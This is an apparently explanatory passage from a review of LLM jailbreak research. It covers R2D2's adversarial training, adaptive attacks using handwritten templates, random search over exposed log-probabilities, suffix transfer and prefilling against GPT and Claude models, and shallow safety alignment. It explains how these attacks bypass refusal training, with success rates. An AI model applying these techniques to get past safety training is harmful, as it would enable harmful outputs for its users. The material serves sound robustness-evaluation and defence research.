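Here $x$ is the attack prompt, $t$ is the affirmative opening and $t_{\text{refusal}}$ is a fixed refusal. The fine-tuning loss measures how badly the model predicts the replies in UltraChat, a public set of conversations.

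Suppose GCG has found a prompt that gives the affirmative opening a probability of 0.90 and the refusal a probability of 0.05. The away loss is then $-\ln 0.10 \approx 2.30$ and the toward loss is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.00$. If training brings the two probabilities to 0.01 and 0.90, the losses fall to about 0.01 and 0.11. (These numbers are invented.)

The away loss almost disappears once an attack stops working, so it mainly affects prompts that still succeed. It doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so a model could satisfy it with gibberish. The toward loss trains the model to refuse. The fine-tuning loss is meant to keep the model generally useful, since a model that refused everything would do well on the other two losses.

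Mazeika and colleagues started from the base version of Mistral-7B, before any fine-tuning as a chatbot. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s. On average, each place in the pool received about 110 GCG steps, compared with 500 in a standard attack.

### R2D2's results on HarmBench

GCG's headline success rate was 5.9% on R2D2, compared with 31.8% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. (The full results give 5.5% and 32.5%.) GCG never succeeded on the 200 requests that resemble AdvBench. R2D2 also remained usable, scoring 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model.

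The table compares R2D2 with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Zephyr-7B, a chatbot built on the same base model as R2D2. The figures cover all 400 text requests.

| Attack | Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the request as written) | About 66% | 14.2% | 0.8% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| Jailbreaks shared online | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Prompts from another model, without feedback | 60.0% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
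| Prompts from another model, selected and refined | 62.0% | 43.5% | 4.3% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

Mazeika and colleagues reported that R2D2 did better than Zephyr against every attack, but that the gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR and TAP. The contrast is even sharper on the AdvBench-like requests, where GCG succeeded 0% of the time and TAP 76.5%. The researchers suggested that developers may need to train against several different attacks.

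R2D2 nevertheless had the third-lowest average attack success rate of all the models, behind the two smaller Llama-2 models. This average depends heavily on which attacks the benchmark contains. Seven of the sixteen text methods optimise a suffix. The full results imply that these seven succeeded on R2D2 2.7% of the time on average, and the other nine 31.4%, so R2D2 would have looked worse with fewer suffix attacks in the benchmark. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the corresponding averages are 13.8% and 4.2%.

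Zephyr is also a weak baseline. Its developers trained it to be helpful but didn't train it to avoid harmful answers, and it complied with 83% of the AdvBench-like requests without any attack. Almost any refusal training would have lowered that rate, so some of R2D2's advantage over Zephyr may come from learning to refuse at all, rather than from training against GCG.

The scores for PAIR and TAP may be too low. Both methods need a language model to write the prompts, and Mazeika and colleagues used Mixtral, an open model, to save money. They acknowledged that this could make the attacks less effective.

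### The example-based template

Andriushchenko and colleagues began with the template that had worked on other models. It succeeded on 8% of requests to R2D2, and adding random search and self-transfer raised this only to 12%, a difference of two requests. They then switched to a template that shows the model an example, a harmful answer to a different request written as numbered steps, followed by the opening of an answer to the new request. The model only has to continue in the same format. This template succeeded on 90% of requests without any search.

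Random search raised the rate to 100%. The target token was now "Step" instead of "Sure", to match the format of the example.

The same templates gave almost the opposite results on Llama-2-Chat:

| Attack | Llama-2-7B-Chat | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main template alone | 0% | 8% |
| Main template, search and self-transfer | 100% | 12% |
| Example-based template alone | 0% | 90% |
| Example-based template with search | 76% (with self-transfer) | 100% |

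On the 13B version of Llama-2-Chat, the example-based template also scored 0% alone, but 88% with search and self-transfer. A tester who ran the best Llama-2 attack unchanged on R2D2 would have measured 12%, and adversarial training would have looked like a success.

The gap between 12% and 90% is 39 of the 50 requests, far too large to be chance. It also doesn't depend on the GPT-4 judge. Under the refusal-phrase rule, the example-based template succeeded on 86% of requests without search and 98% with it, and the strongest attack succeeded on 96% when Llama Guard 2 was the judge.

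The 12% result suggests that R2D2's resistance to suffixes is at least partly real, because random search needs no gradients and still found few suffixes that worked with the main template. GCG's low success rate against R2D2 was weaker evidence, since it could have come from useless gradients, as with most of the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke.

TAP had already reached a 61% success rate against R2D2 on HarmBench, so it would be misleading to say that adaptation raised the rate from 6% to 100%. TAP's 76.5% on the AdvBench-like requests is a fairer comparison, though the requests and the judge still differ from those in the EPFL study. HarmBench's own results were enough to show that R2D2 wasn't robust in general. The adaptive attack showed that even R2D2's worst score in the benchmark understated its vulnerability, and that a single handwritten template could beat that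 score without a search or a second model to write prompts.

### Whether R2D2 had learned to refuse one prompt structure

To explain the result, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that R2D2 learned in training to refuse one prompt structure, a request followed by an adversarial suffix, and that a prompt with a different structure avoids the refusal. They tried the new template for this reason, but didn't test the explanation separately.

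R2D2 must have learned something broader than refusing requests that end in strange strings. The narrower explanation fits the low success rates of all seven suffix attacks and the high rates for PAIR and TAP, which produce ordinary text, but it doesn't fit other results in HarmBench. Jailbreaks shared online, which have no optimised suffix, worked on R2D2 only 13.6% of the time, compared with 66.0% on Zephyr. AutoDAN's readable prompts also did far worse on R2D2 than on Zephyr.

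R2D2 may have learned to refuse harmful requests that appear as plain instructions. The jailbreaks shared online and the main EPFL template surround the request with other text but keep its wording. PAIR and TAP reword the request. The example-based template replaces the instruction with the beginning of an answer to it.

Results from *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) support this account. Changing requests from the present to the future tense raised the success rate on R2D2 from 21–34% to 65–94%, depending on the judge. These prompts contained no suffix or harmful example. The study's main experiments allowed 20 rewordings of each request, so a single rewording would probably succeed less often.

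However, rewording alone can't fully explain the success of PAIR and TAP against R2D2. In one HarmBench attack, another model writes new prompts without feedback from the target, and R2D2 resisted these well (a 7.2% attack success rate). PAIR and TAP have the advantage of revising a prompt after it fails.

The 90% may be due to a lack of other safety training, rather than a side effect of R2D2's adversarial training against GCG. R2D2 was fine-tuned for only 500 steps from a base model, which mainly learns to continue text, so it might readily imitate an example in its prompt, whatever it had learned about suffixes. Llama-2-Chat, by contrast, went through several rounds in which people searched for jailbreaks by hand and Meta trained it on the results.

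The existing figures can't settle this. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the example-based template on R2D2 and two sizes of Llama-2-Chat, but not on Zephyr or on a version of R2D2 without the adversarial training. The two templates also differ in several ways. The main one lists rules and states the request, while the other gives an example and doesn't state the request as an instruction, and the search uses a different target token for each.

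A controlled test would fine-tune three copies of the same base model on the same conversations. One copy would get no refusal training, another would learn to refuse harmful requests as written, and the third would go through R2D2's full procedure. If the example-based template worked equally well on the two copies trained to refuse, training against GCG would not be the cause of the weakness.

The tester would also change the template one element at a time, for instance by adding the example to the main template or moving the optimised string from the end of the prompt to the beginning. If R2D2 had learned the position of the suffix, moving it should make the attack more successful. All these comparisons would need the same requests, judge and number of attempts.

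R2D2 was easy to jailbreak either way, but the reason affects what developers should do next. If R2D2 learned too narrow a pattern, they need to train against more varied attacks. If it had too little safety training, adding GCG to a more thorough programme might work much better than it did for R2D2.

Language models are also harder to cover with adversarial training than image classifiers. An attacker who alters an image usually has to stay within a small distance of the original, so training can concentrate on that region. Mazeika and colleagues note that a jailbreak can be any text that produces the harmful answer. GCG suffixes are a tiny part of what an attacker could write.

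### Adversarial training after R2D2

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) applied R2D2's method to three models with between 500 million and 4 billion parameters. After this training, GCG succeeded on 11% to 36% of requests. PAIR had worked fairly well on the original R2D2, but here its success rate fell by at least 50 percentage points on each model, to between 10% and 34%. The method can therefore protect against some attacks very unlike GCG, though how well varies by model.

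The same study included an attack called SimpleAdaptive, presumably based on the EPFL work. Its success rate fell from between 30% and 80% to 0% on all three models. This is limited evidence for R2D2's robustness, because the attack has more than one template and the study reports only one figure per model. If the study used the main template, a score near zero would be expected given the 8% on the original R2D2. The example-based template might have done much better.

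R2D2's method gave almost no protection against Crescendo, an attack that approaches the harmful request gradually over several turns of conversation. Crescendo still succeeded on 34% to 46% of requests, at most three percentage points less than before the training. R2D2's pool contains nothing resembling such a conversation.

Other researchers tried to reduce the computation that adversarial training requires. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) describes two methods, CAT and CAPO, that alter the vectors a model uses to represent tokens instead of choosing new tokens. Vectors, like pixels, can change by tiny amounts, so gradients show how to alter them without testing hundreds of candidate prompts. By the study's estimate, generating one attack for R2D2 takes about 128 times as much computation as for CAT or CAPO, and the whole training run takes 299 times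 as much.

An altered vector usually matches no real token, so nobody could type such an attack into a chatbot. The method works only if a model that learns to resist these impossible inputs also resists real ones. CAT and CAPO both resisted attacks made of real tokens better than R2D2 did on average, although CAT did slightly worse than R2D2 on standard tests of usefulness. Like R2D2, CAT trains on additional ordinary data to preserve the model's abilities, while CAPO uses no such data.

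*MixAT* (2025) combines attacks on the vectors with persuasive rewordings of harmful requests, much like the more varied training attacks that Mazeika and colleagues had called for. One experiment on Zephyr-7B compared generating new attacks throughout training with using attacks generated in advance. The version with new attacks did better on seven of eight measures of attack success, and its worst score was 15%, against 25% for the version with fixed attacks. This supports R2D2's central idea that the attacks should change along with the model.

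The MixAT paper also reports tests against attacks that weren't used in training. BEAST succeeded on 87.5% of requests to the undefended Zephyr and on none to the version trained with MixAT. The improved few-shot attack of Zheng and colleagues shows the model harmful examples, as does the template that defeated R2D2. The paper reports that MixAT withstood this attack too, so MixAT seems to have avoided R2D2's most obvious weakness.

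These are better tests than a rerun of the training attack, but both used existing algorithms, so they provide little evidence of how MixAT would perform against an attacker who studies it and looks for what its training missed. BEAST also scored 0% on a Zephyr model trained with CAT, so it can't show whether MixAT or CAT is stronger. The results come in steps of 2.5 percentage points, which suggests a test set of 40 requests. If so, a score of 0% is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

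Researchers working on other kinds of defence have also used HarmBench's attacks. *Reasoning-to-Defend* (2025), which trains models to reason about safety as they answer, used PAIR, AutoDAN and two other HarmBench attacks that use a language model to write prompts. Sharing attacks makes results easier to compare, but a defence can do well against all four and still have a weakness that none of them exposes.

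Even a shared set of attacks doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested five families of attack on seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It found that size doesn't predict robustness, as Mazeika and colleagues had found within model families, and that the models' ranking changed with how success was measured. To claim that one adversarially trained model is safer than another, researchers therefore need attacks designed for each model and a judge they have checked against human verdicts.

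## GPT models: searching through an interface that shows some probabilities

Unlike Llama-2-Chat and R2D2, OpenAI's GPT models are closed. Customers send prompts through the company's programming interface and get back text, along with a few probabilities if they request them. Those probabilities were enough for Andriushchenko and colleagues to run random search on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with all 50 requests without search.

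### What the interface shows

OpenAI added log-probabilities to its chat interface on 15 December 2023, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. For each token in an answer, customers could see its log-probability and those of the most likely alternatives. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide from the following week, gives a maximum of five alternatives. The limit had risen to 20 by early March 2024, which is the limit the EPFL team worked with.

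One ordinary use of the feature is to check how confident a model is in its answer. In the guide's example, a model sorts news headlines into categories. For one headline, "Art" has a log-probability of −0.028, or 97%, and "Sports" has −4.28, or 1.4%. For another, the second token on the list has a log-probability of −18.75, or about 1 chance in 140 million. The list can therefore include tokens that would almost never appear in an answer.

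Seeing the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens lets an attacker track "Sure" while the model is still refusing. But "Sure" has to be on the list, because otherwise the search has no score to improve. *PAL* (2024), which describes an earlier attack on GPT models, notes that "Sure" is often missing from the top five in normal use. Andriushchenko and colleagues didn't find the limit of 20 a serious obstacle, since a suitable prompt can often bring the token onto the list before the search begins.

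### Why random search works here and GCG doesn't

Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, pointed out that GCG needs the model's weights only to compute the gradients it uses to shortlist replacements. Choosing the best candidate from the shortlist requires only the model's probabilities, so an attacker can do this step through an interface that shows them.

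GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix has about two million possible single-token replacements. Gradients give a rough ranking of them all at once, whereas an attacker using the interface would have to send a separate query for each. The attacker also cannot estimate the gradient by making tiny changes to the input, because the interface accepts only whole tokens.

Random search skips the shortlist and tests random changes directly. This makes it less effective, but by less than one might expect. Hayase and colleagues describe the gradient as a rather weak signal, which is why GCG still has to run the model to check its candidates.

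They also tried replacing the gradient with a second, open model. The attack uses this model to make the shortlist, then queries the target to choose from it. This was harder than an ordinary jailbreak because the target had to produce an exact harmful string. None of the prompts optimised entirely on Vicuna-13B worked on Vicuna-7B, but 39% worked when the 13B model was used only for the shortlist and the 7B model for the final choice. Because the two models are closely related, this is good evidence that feedback from the target itself helps a lot.

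The same method got a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to produce 79.6% of 574 target strings for no more than 10 cents each. The whole experiment cost $80. About 28% of the strings needed no optimisation, because the starting prompt repeated the target and the model kept repeating it.

The EPFL attack needs fewer queries per step because it scores a single target token, which takes only one query per candidate. *PAL* scores a whole affirmative phrase, averaging about 18 tokens, and compares 32 candidates at a time. Each of its steps therefore takes more than a thousand queries, and a budget of 25,000 queries allows only 21 steps.

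### Results on three GPT models

The table compares the EPFL attacks with the best earlier results that Andriushchenko and colleagues list. An asterisk marks a figure from HarmBench.

| Model | Best earlier attack | Template alone | Template with search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94% (persuasive rewording) | 100% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59%* (TAP prompts transferred from another model) | 28% | 96% |
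| GPT-4o, standard template | – | 0% | Little improvement |
| GPT-4o, rewritten template | – | 72% | 100% |

The 100% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo is the least surprising result, because the researchers had tuned the template's rules one at a time on this model. Other attacks had also often succeeded against it, with PAIR reaching 60%, TAP 80% and transferred GCG suffixes 86%. The result still matters for testing because a single handwritten template did better than any of these algorithms.

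The template alone failed on 36 of the 50 requests to GPT-4 Turbo. Search and self-transfer succeeded on 34 of those, raising the success rate from 28% to 96%. Both rates come from the same requests and judge, so the increase shows how much the visible probabilities helped on this model, though the published figures don't separate the contribution of the search from that of self-transfer. The comparison with the earlier 59% is looser because HarmBench used different requests and a different judge.

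### What a score of zero meant for GPT-4o

GPT-4o refused all 50 requests in the standard template, and adding random search didn't help much. Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote the template for GPT-4o and split it between the system prompt and the user's message. The new version worked on 36 requests without search, and the other 14 succeeded with search and self-transfer. A tester who had tried only the standard template and random search would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

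Testing more requests with the same template wouldn't have measured how well other templates work. Zero successes in 500 random requests, rather than in 50, would lower the upper limit on the true success rate from about 6% to 0.6% at 95% confidence, but only for the template tested.

Search and self-transfer overcame an initial score of zero on Llama-2-7B without any rewriting of the prompt. GPT-4o also started at zero, but searching from the same text made almost no progress. A model can therefore score zero whether it would comply after a search or would need a different prompt first, and the score alone can't show which.

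OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o on similar prompts, which could explain the 0% result. The EPFL preprint came out in April 2024, and OpenAI released GPT-4o through its interface on 13 May. There is no evidence that the company used the template in training, and better safety training in general could have had the same effect. If OpenAI did train on the template, the 0% would come from testing the model on a fixed set of prompts it had already been trained on.

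The published template's zero success rate had some value for OpenAI, because people who copied the template would fail and an attacker had to do new work by hand, though only once.

### How noise misleads the search

Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times and recorded the log-probability of the first token in each answer. They set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely token, and fixed the seed, the number that controls random choices. The log-probability still varied, though it should have been the same every time.

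The experiment doesn't show what causes the variation. A common explanation is that a large service processes many customers' queries together, and the other queries in a batch slightly affect rounding.

Whatever its source, the noise interferes with the search's only rule, which is to keep a change if the score goes up. In an invented example, the true log-probability of "Sure" starts at −3.0.

| Try | True value | Value returned | Decision | Was it right? |
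|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −3.0 | −3.0 | | |
| 1 | −3.2 | −2.7 | Keep | No, the suffix got worse |
| 2 | −2.9 | −3.0 | Reject | No, it beats the current −3.2 |
| 3 | −2.8 | −2.9 | Reject | No, it also beats −3.2 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −1.7 | Keep | Yes |

The first error causes the next two. The search accepted a worse suffix because it happened to score too high, at −2.7, and now compares every later candidate with that score. It won't change the suffix again until it finds a large improvement.

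If each reading has random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the attacker averages $n$ readings of both the old and the new suffix, the chance of preferring a suffix that is worse by $d$ is

$$P(\text{wrong choice}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and one reading each, a suffix that is worse by 0.2 wins 32% of the time, while one that is worse by 1.0 wins less than 1% of the time. Averaging four readings cuts the 32% to 17% but takes four times as many queries. Noise therefore does most damage when the remaining improvements are small, and an attacker can buy some of the lost accuracy back.

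The 96% success rate on GPT-4 Turbo shows that noise of this size didn't protect the model, though Andriushchenko and colleagues think it made the search less effective. In that respect, the noise resembles the useless gradients of the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke.

### Changes to the interface

OpenAI had already stopped giving log-probabilities for text supplied by the customer around September 2023, according to Hayase and colleagues. Until then, an attacker could put a target phrase in the prompt and read its probability directly.

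Attacks published in February 2024 found the probabilities of tokens outside the visible top five by using logit bias, a setting meant to make a model favour or avoid chosen tokens by raising or lowering their scores. *PAL* and a paper by Hayase and colleagues both raised a hidden token's score enough to bring it into the top five, then calculated what its probability would have been without the increase.

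In early March the setting stopped working that way, and users on OpenAI's developer forum noticed within days. One user, in *Logit_bias does not work now*, dated the change to 3 March and found that the bias still affected which tokens the model chose but no longer changed the returned log-probabilities. Another, in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dated it to 4 March and added that the list now showed 20 tokens instead of five.

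OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response to research showing that part of a model could be stolen through them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used log-probabilities and logit bias to reconstruct the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. This layer turns a model's internal state into a score for every token. They estimated that reconstructing the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. They told the affected companies before publishing.

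A measure against theft accidentally broke two jailbreak attacks. At about the same time, the interface began listing the top 20 tokens instead of the top five, which made random search easier because "Sure" only had to be among those 20.

Researchers disagree about how thoroughly the change defeated the earlier attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues call them ineffective. Hayase and colleagues write that in May 2024 an attacker could still infer the hidden values, though at a much higher cost. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) supports the second view, saying that a user can recover a token's log-probability from OpenAI's interface with extra queries, and that the number of queries grows only slowly with the precision required. The original attack code may have stopped working, but the information was still available to someone willing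 to pay for the extra queries.

### Which current models return log-probabilities

OpenAI's strongest current model, GPT-6 Astra, doesn't return log-probabilities. The company's changelog entry for the model, released on 3 September 2026, lists them as unsupported, along with custom temperature settings.

For the rest of the family, access to log-probabilities depends on reasoning effort, a setting for how much intermediate text a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless this setting is "none". Some models don't offer "none", so log-probabilities aren't available for them at all.

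| Model | Can reasoning be switched off? | Log-probabilities, as of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | Not supported |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Not supported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | Apparently available with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | Apparently available with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Apparently available with reasoning off |

The last three entries are inferred from the guide, which doesn't guarantee that these models return the values. Tests of earlier models are a reason for some caution. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tried several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. They got log-probabilities for the tokens in the answer, but requests for two or more alternatives often returned a server error. An attacker needs the alternatives because, when a model refuses, the log-probability of "Sure" can appear only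 among them.

The restriction on reasoning models is older than GPT-6. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces it to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning would hamper this attack even if OpenAI showed the probabilities, because the first word of the answer depends on the intermediate text, which can differ each time. One reading for "Sure" would then reflect that text as well as the suffix, and the search would face much more noise than it did on GPT-4 Turbo.

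### What hiding the numbers achieves

The 2024 results give a rough idea of how much log-probabilities helped the attacker. They made no difference on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4o, the rewritten template had already succeeded on 36 requests, and methods that used the probabilities succeeded on 14 more. On GPT-4 Turbo, those methods added 34 successes, so hiding the probabilities would have protected that model the most.

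Even that probably overstates how much hiding the probabilities protects a model. An attacker who can't search can still write a better template, and on GPT-4o this helped more than searching did. PAIR and TAP, which use only the model's answers, succeeded on about a third of HarmBench's requests to GPT-4 Turbo. A suffix found on a model that shows probabilities can also work on one that hides them, as it did on several Claude models.

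Withholding log-probabilities also hurts honest customers, who lose an easy way to check a model's confidence in a classification or to send doubtful cases to a person.

Hiding the probabilities also makes outside tests harder to interpret. Suppose a researcher who can see only text gets a 5% success rate on a new model. The rate may be low partly because the interface hides the probabilities, and not only because the model has learned to refuse. The developer can still read every probability, and could run the search internally to check whether working suffixes exist. If they do, the public model's safety depends on outsiders not finding them by other means.

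## Claude models: transferred prompts and prefilled answers

Anthropic's interface for its Claude models doesn't return log-probabilities, so random search has no score to improve. Andriushchenko and colleagues used two other methods. For the transfer attack, they took a suffix that random search had found on GPT-4 and sent it to Claude inside their main template. For prefilling, they supplied the first words of Claude's answer. According to the GPT-4 judge, prefilling worked on all 50 requests for every Claude model they tried, although the figure for Claude 2.1 is unreliable.

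GCG and PAIR had rarely worked on Claude, and persuasive rewording had failed on every request to Claude 2.0, even with ten attempts per request. A method that asks the model to adopt a persona had reached a 61% success rate on Claude 2.0, but on a different set of requests.

### The suffix from GPT-4

Because the attack on Claude involved no search, a restart meant sending the same prompt again. The researchers set the temperature to one, which made Claude's output partly random, so it could refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next.

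The transfer attack eventually succeeded on 100% of requests to Claude 3 Sonnet and 96% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It never succeeded on Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus, even with 100 attempts at each of the 50 requests. Success on one model was therefore a poor predictor of success on another, even between Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, which are different sizes of the same generation.

The table shows how much the suffix contributed. In all three columns, the template's rules are in the system prompt and the request is in the user's message. The template-only figures come from the study's separate tests of prefilling, which involved no search.

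| Model | Template alone, one attempt | With GPT-4 suffix, one attempt | With GPT-4 suffix, up to 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 70% | 40% | 54% |
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 90% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 68% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 70% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 96% | 96% |

On Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, the attack's success depended almost entirely on the suffix. Andriushchenko and colleagues show one request to Claude 3 Sonnet, at temperature zero, that the model refused without the suffix but complied with when the suffix was added.

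On Claude 2.0, the template alone worked on 92% of requests at the first attempt, so the 100% success rate for that model is weak evidence that suffixes transfer. On Claude Instant 1.2, the attack did worse with the suffix than without it.

The template's position also mattered. When the researchers put the whole prompt in the user's message, the transfer attack succeeded on 2% of requests to Claude 2.0 at the first attempt. Moving the rules to the system prompt raised the rate to 90%. On Claude 3 Sonnet, the same change lowered the rate from 86% to 70%.

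### How prefilling works

A program that uses a chat model sends it a list of messages, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's. Usually the last message is the user's, and the model writes a reply. If the last message is labelled as the assistant's, a model that supports prefilling continues from where that message stops.

Anthropic offered prefilling as an ordinary feature. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping introductions, producing data in a fixed format and keeping a character consistent in role-play. For example, a developer who wants a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question can write the start of Claude's answer and stop just before the letter.

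To use prefilling as an attack, someone sends a harmful request and begins the answer with a sentence that agrees to it. The log-probability of a complete harmful answer has two parts:

$$\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request}) = \log p(\text{opening} \mid \text{request}) + \log p(\text{rest} \mid \text{request}, \text{opening})$$

Safety training can make the whole answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its opening. GCG and random search raise that probability again. Prefilling makes it irrelevant because the attacker writes the opening, so success depends only on how likely the model is to continue once it appears to have agreed.

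### What the template, the prefilled words and the restarts each added

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the attack with some of its parts removed. All figures use the GPT-4 judge.

| Model | Template only, one attempt | Prefilled words only, one attempt | Both, one attempt | Both, up to 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 70% | 72% | 82% | 100% |
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 30% | 92% | 100% |
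| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 16% | 14% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 64% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 34% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 64% | 76% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 36% | 100% | 100% |

Claude 3 Opus had resisted the template and 5,000 attempts with the GPT-4 suffix, but prefilling the start of its answer, without the template, worked on 64% of requests at the first attempt. On Claude 2.0, prefilling did not raise the template's first-attempt success rate.

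On Claude 3 Sonnet, neither the transferred prompt template nor the prefilled answer worked well alone, but together they succeeded on 98% of requests. A plausible reason is that the prefilled words get the model past the point where it would normally refuse, and the template gives instructions on how to continue and which refusal phrases to avoid. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

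Restarts made little difference on Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the first attempt already succeeded on at least 96% of requests. They helped more on Claude 3 Opus, where 12 requests failed the first time, and most on Claude 2.1. Restarts could also partly replace the template. With prefilled words only, the attack succeeded within ten attempts on 54% to 98% of requests, depending on the model.

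The 98% figure is for Claude 3 Haiku. The rule that looks for refusal phrases scored the same answers at only 32%, but with the template it scored Haiku at 90%. The template forbids many of the phrases the rule looks for, so a high score from the rule is partly due to the template's wording.

### Claude 2.1 and the number of attempts

Claude 2.1 resisted the attacks better than any other Claude model in the study, including the newer ones. Used together against it, the template and prefilled words succeeded on 14% of requests at the first attempt, 64% within ten attempts and 100% within 100.

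If every attempt on every request had the same chance $p$ of success, and the attempts were independent, the expected success rate after $n$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.14$ and $n = 10$, this gives $1 - 0.86^{10} \approx 78\%$, or 39 of the 50 requests. The attack succeeded on 32.

A likely explanation is that some requests are harder than others. Once an attempt on an easy request has succeeded, more attempts don't raise the success rate, while a hard request can fail all ten times. The average success rate after ten attempts is therefore lower than it would be if every request had the average chance of success on each attempt. The table uses invented groups of requests to show one mixture that fits the results.

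| Requests | Chance per attempt | Success within 10 attempts | Success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 easier ones | 24% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 25 harder ones | 4% | 34% | 98% |
| All 50 | 14% | 64% | 99% |
| Claude 2.1 in the study | 14% | 64% | 100% |

The gap could also be due to chance. The 14% is only seven requests, and if every request had a 10% chance of success per attempt, seven first-attempt successes instead of the expected five would not be unusual. At that rate, about 65% of requests would succeed within ten attempts.

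The transfer attack provides much better evidence that some requests are more likely to succeed than others. On Claude Instant 1.2, it succeeded on 40% of requests at the first attempt. If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, the success rate should have passed 99% within ten attempts. It reached 52%, and another 90 attempts at each remaining request added only one success. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two requests failed at the first attempt, and the success rate was still 96% after 100 attempts. A tester therefore can't calculate a persistent attacker's success rate from the single-attempt rate, and has to run the extra attempts.

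### False positives on Claude 2.1

Andriushchenko and colleagues inspected the answers by hand and found that GPT-4 had wrongly judged a significant number of Claude 2.1's answers to be successful attacks, which they rarely saw with other models. In both of their published examples, Claude agreed to the request in its opening sentence, then copied the template's outline of numbered steps without putting any instructions in it. GPT-4 gave both answers 10 out of 10, and both also passed the refusal-phrase rule.

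These errors matter more as the number of attempts grows, because a single score of 10 counts as a success. If the judge wrongly gave a 10 to 3% of empty answers (an invented rate), the chance of at least one such error over 100 attempts would be $1 - 0.97^{100}$, or about 95%. The measured attack success rate could then be close to 100% even for a model that never produced anything harmful.

The researchers mark the 100% for Claude 2.1 with a warning but don't correct it. For the same experiment, the refusal-phrase rule gave 86% in one of their tables and 80% in another, but neither figure is a reliable correction, because empty outlines contain no refusal phrases. On the first attempt, the rule counted 68% of the answers as successful, while GPT-4 as judge counted 14%. Many of the answers that account for the difference may have been empty outlines.

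The researchers describe the false positives on Claude 2.1 as occasional, so the model was clearly not immune. But the attack's true success rate against it after 100 attempts is unknown, and an attacker would have to separate the real answers from the empty ones. The claim that the attacks reached 100% on every Claude model is much better supported for the other models.

### Why the first few words matter so much

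The usual explanation for why prefilling works is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and call it shallow safety alignment. A model can then look safe in ordinary tests because it almost always opens with a refusal, even though it is almost as likely as before to continue a harmful answer once one has begun.

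Their evidence comes mostly from Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, because Meta and Google released both the base and safety-trained versions of each. Given 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Qi and colleagues then made base models, which had no safety training, begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of instructions that got harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the base Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the base Gemma. The models had evidently learned from ordinary text that a refusal tends to continue as a refusal. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by making such an opening likely, without changing how the model continues after it.

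To check whether it had done so, they compared each safety-trained model with its base version at every position in a set of harmful answers. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as they differ:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{p_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

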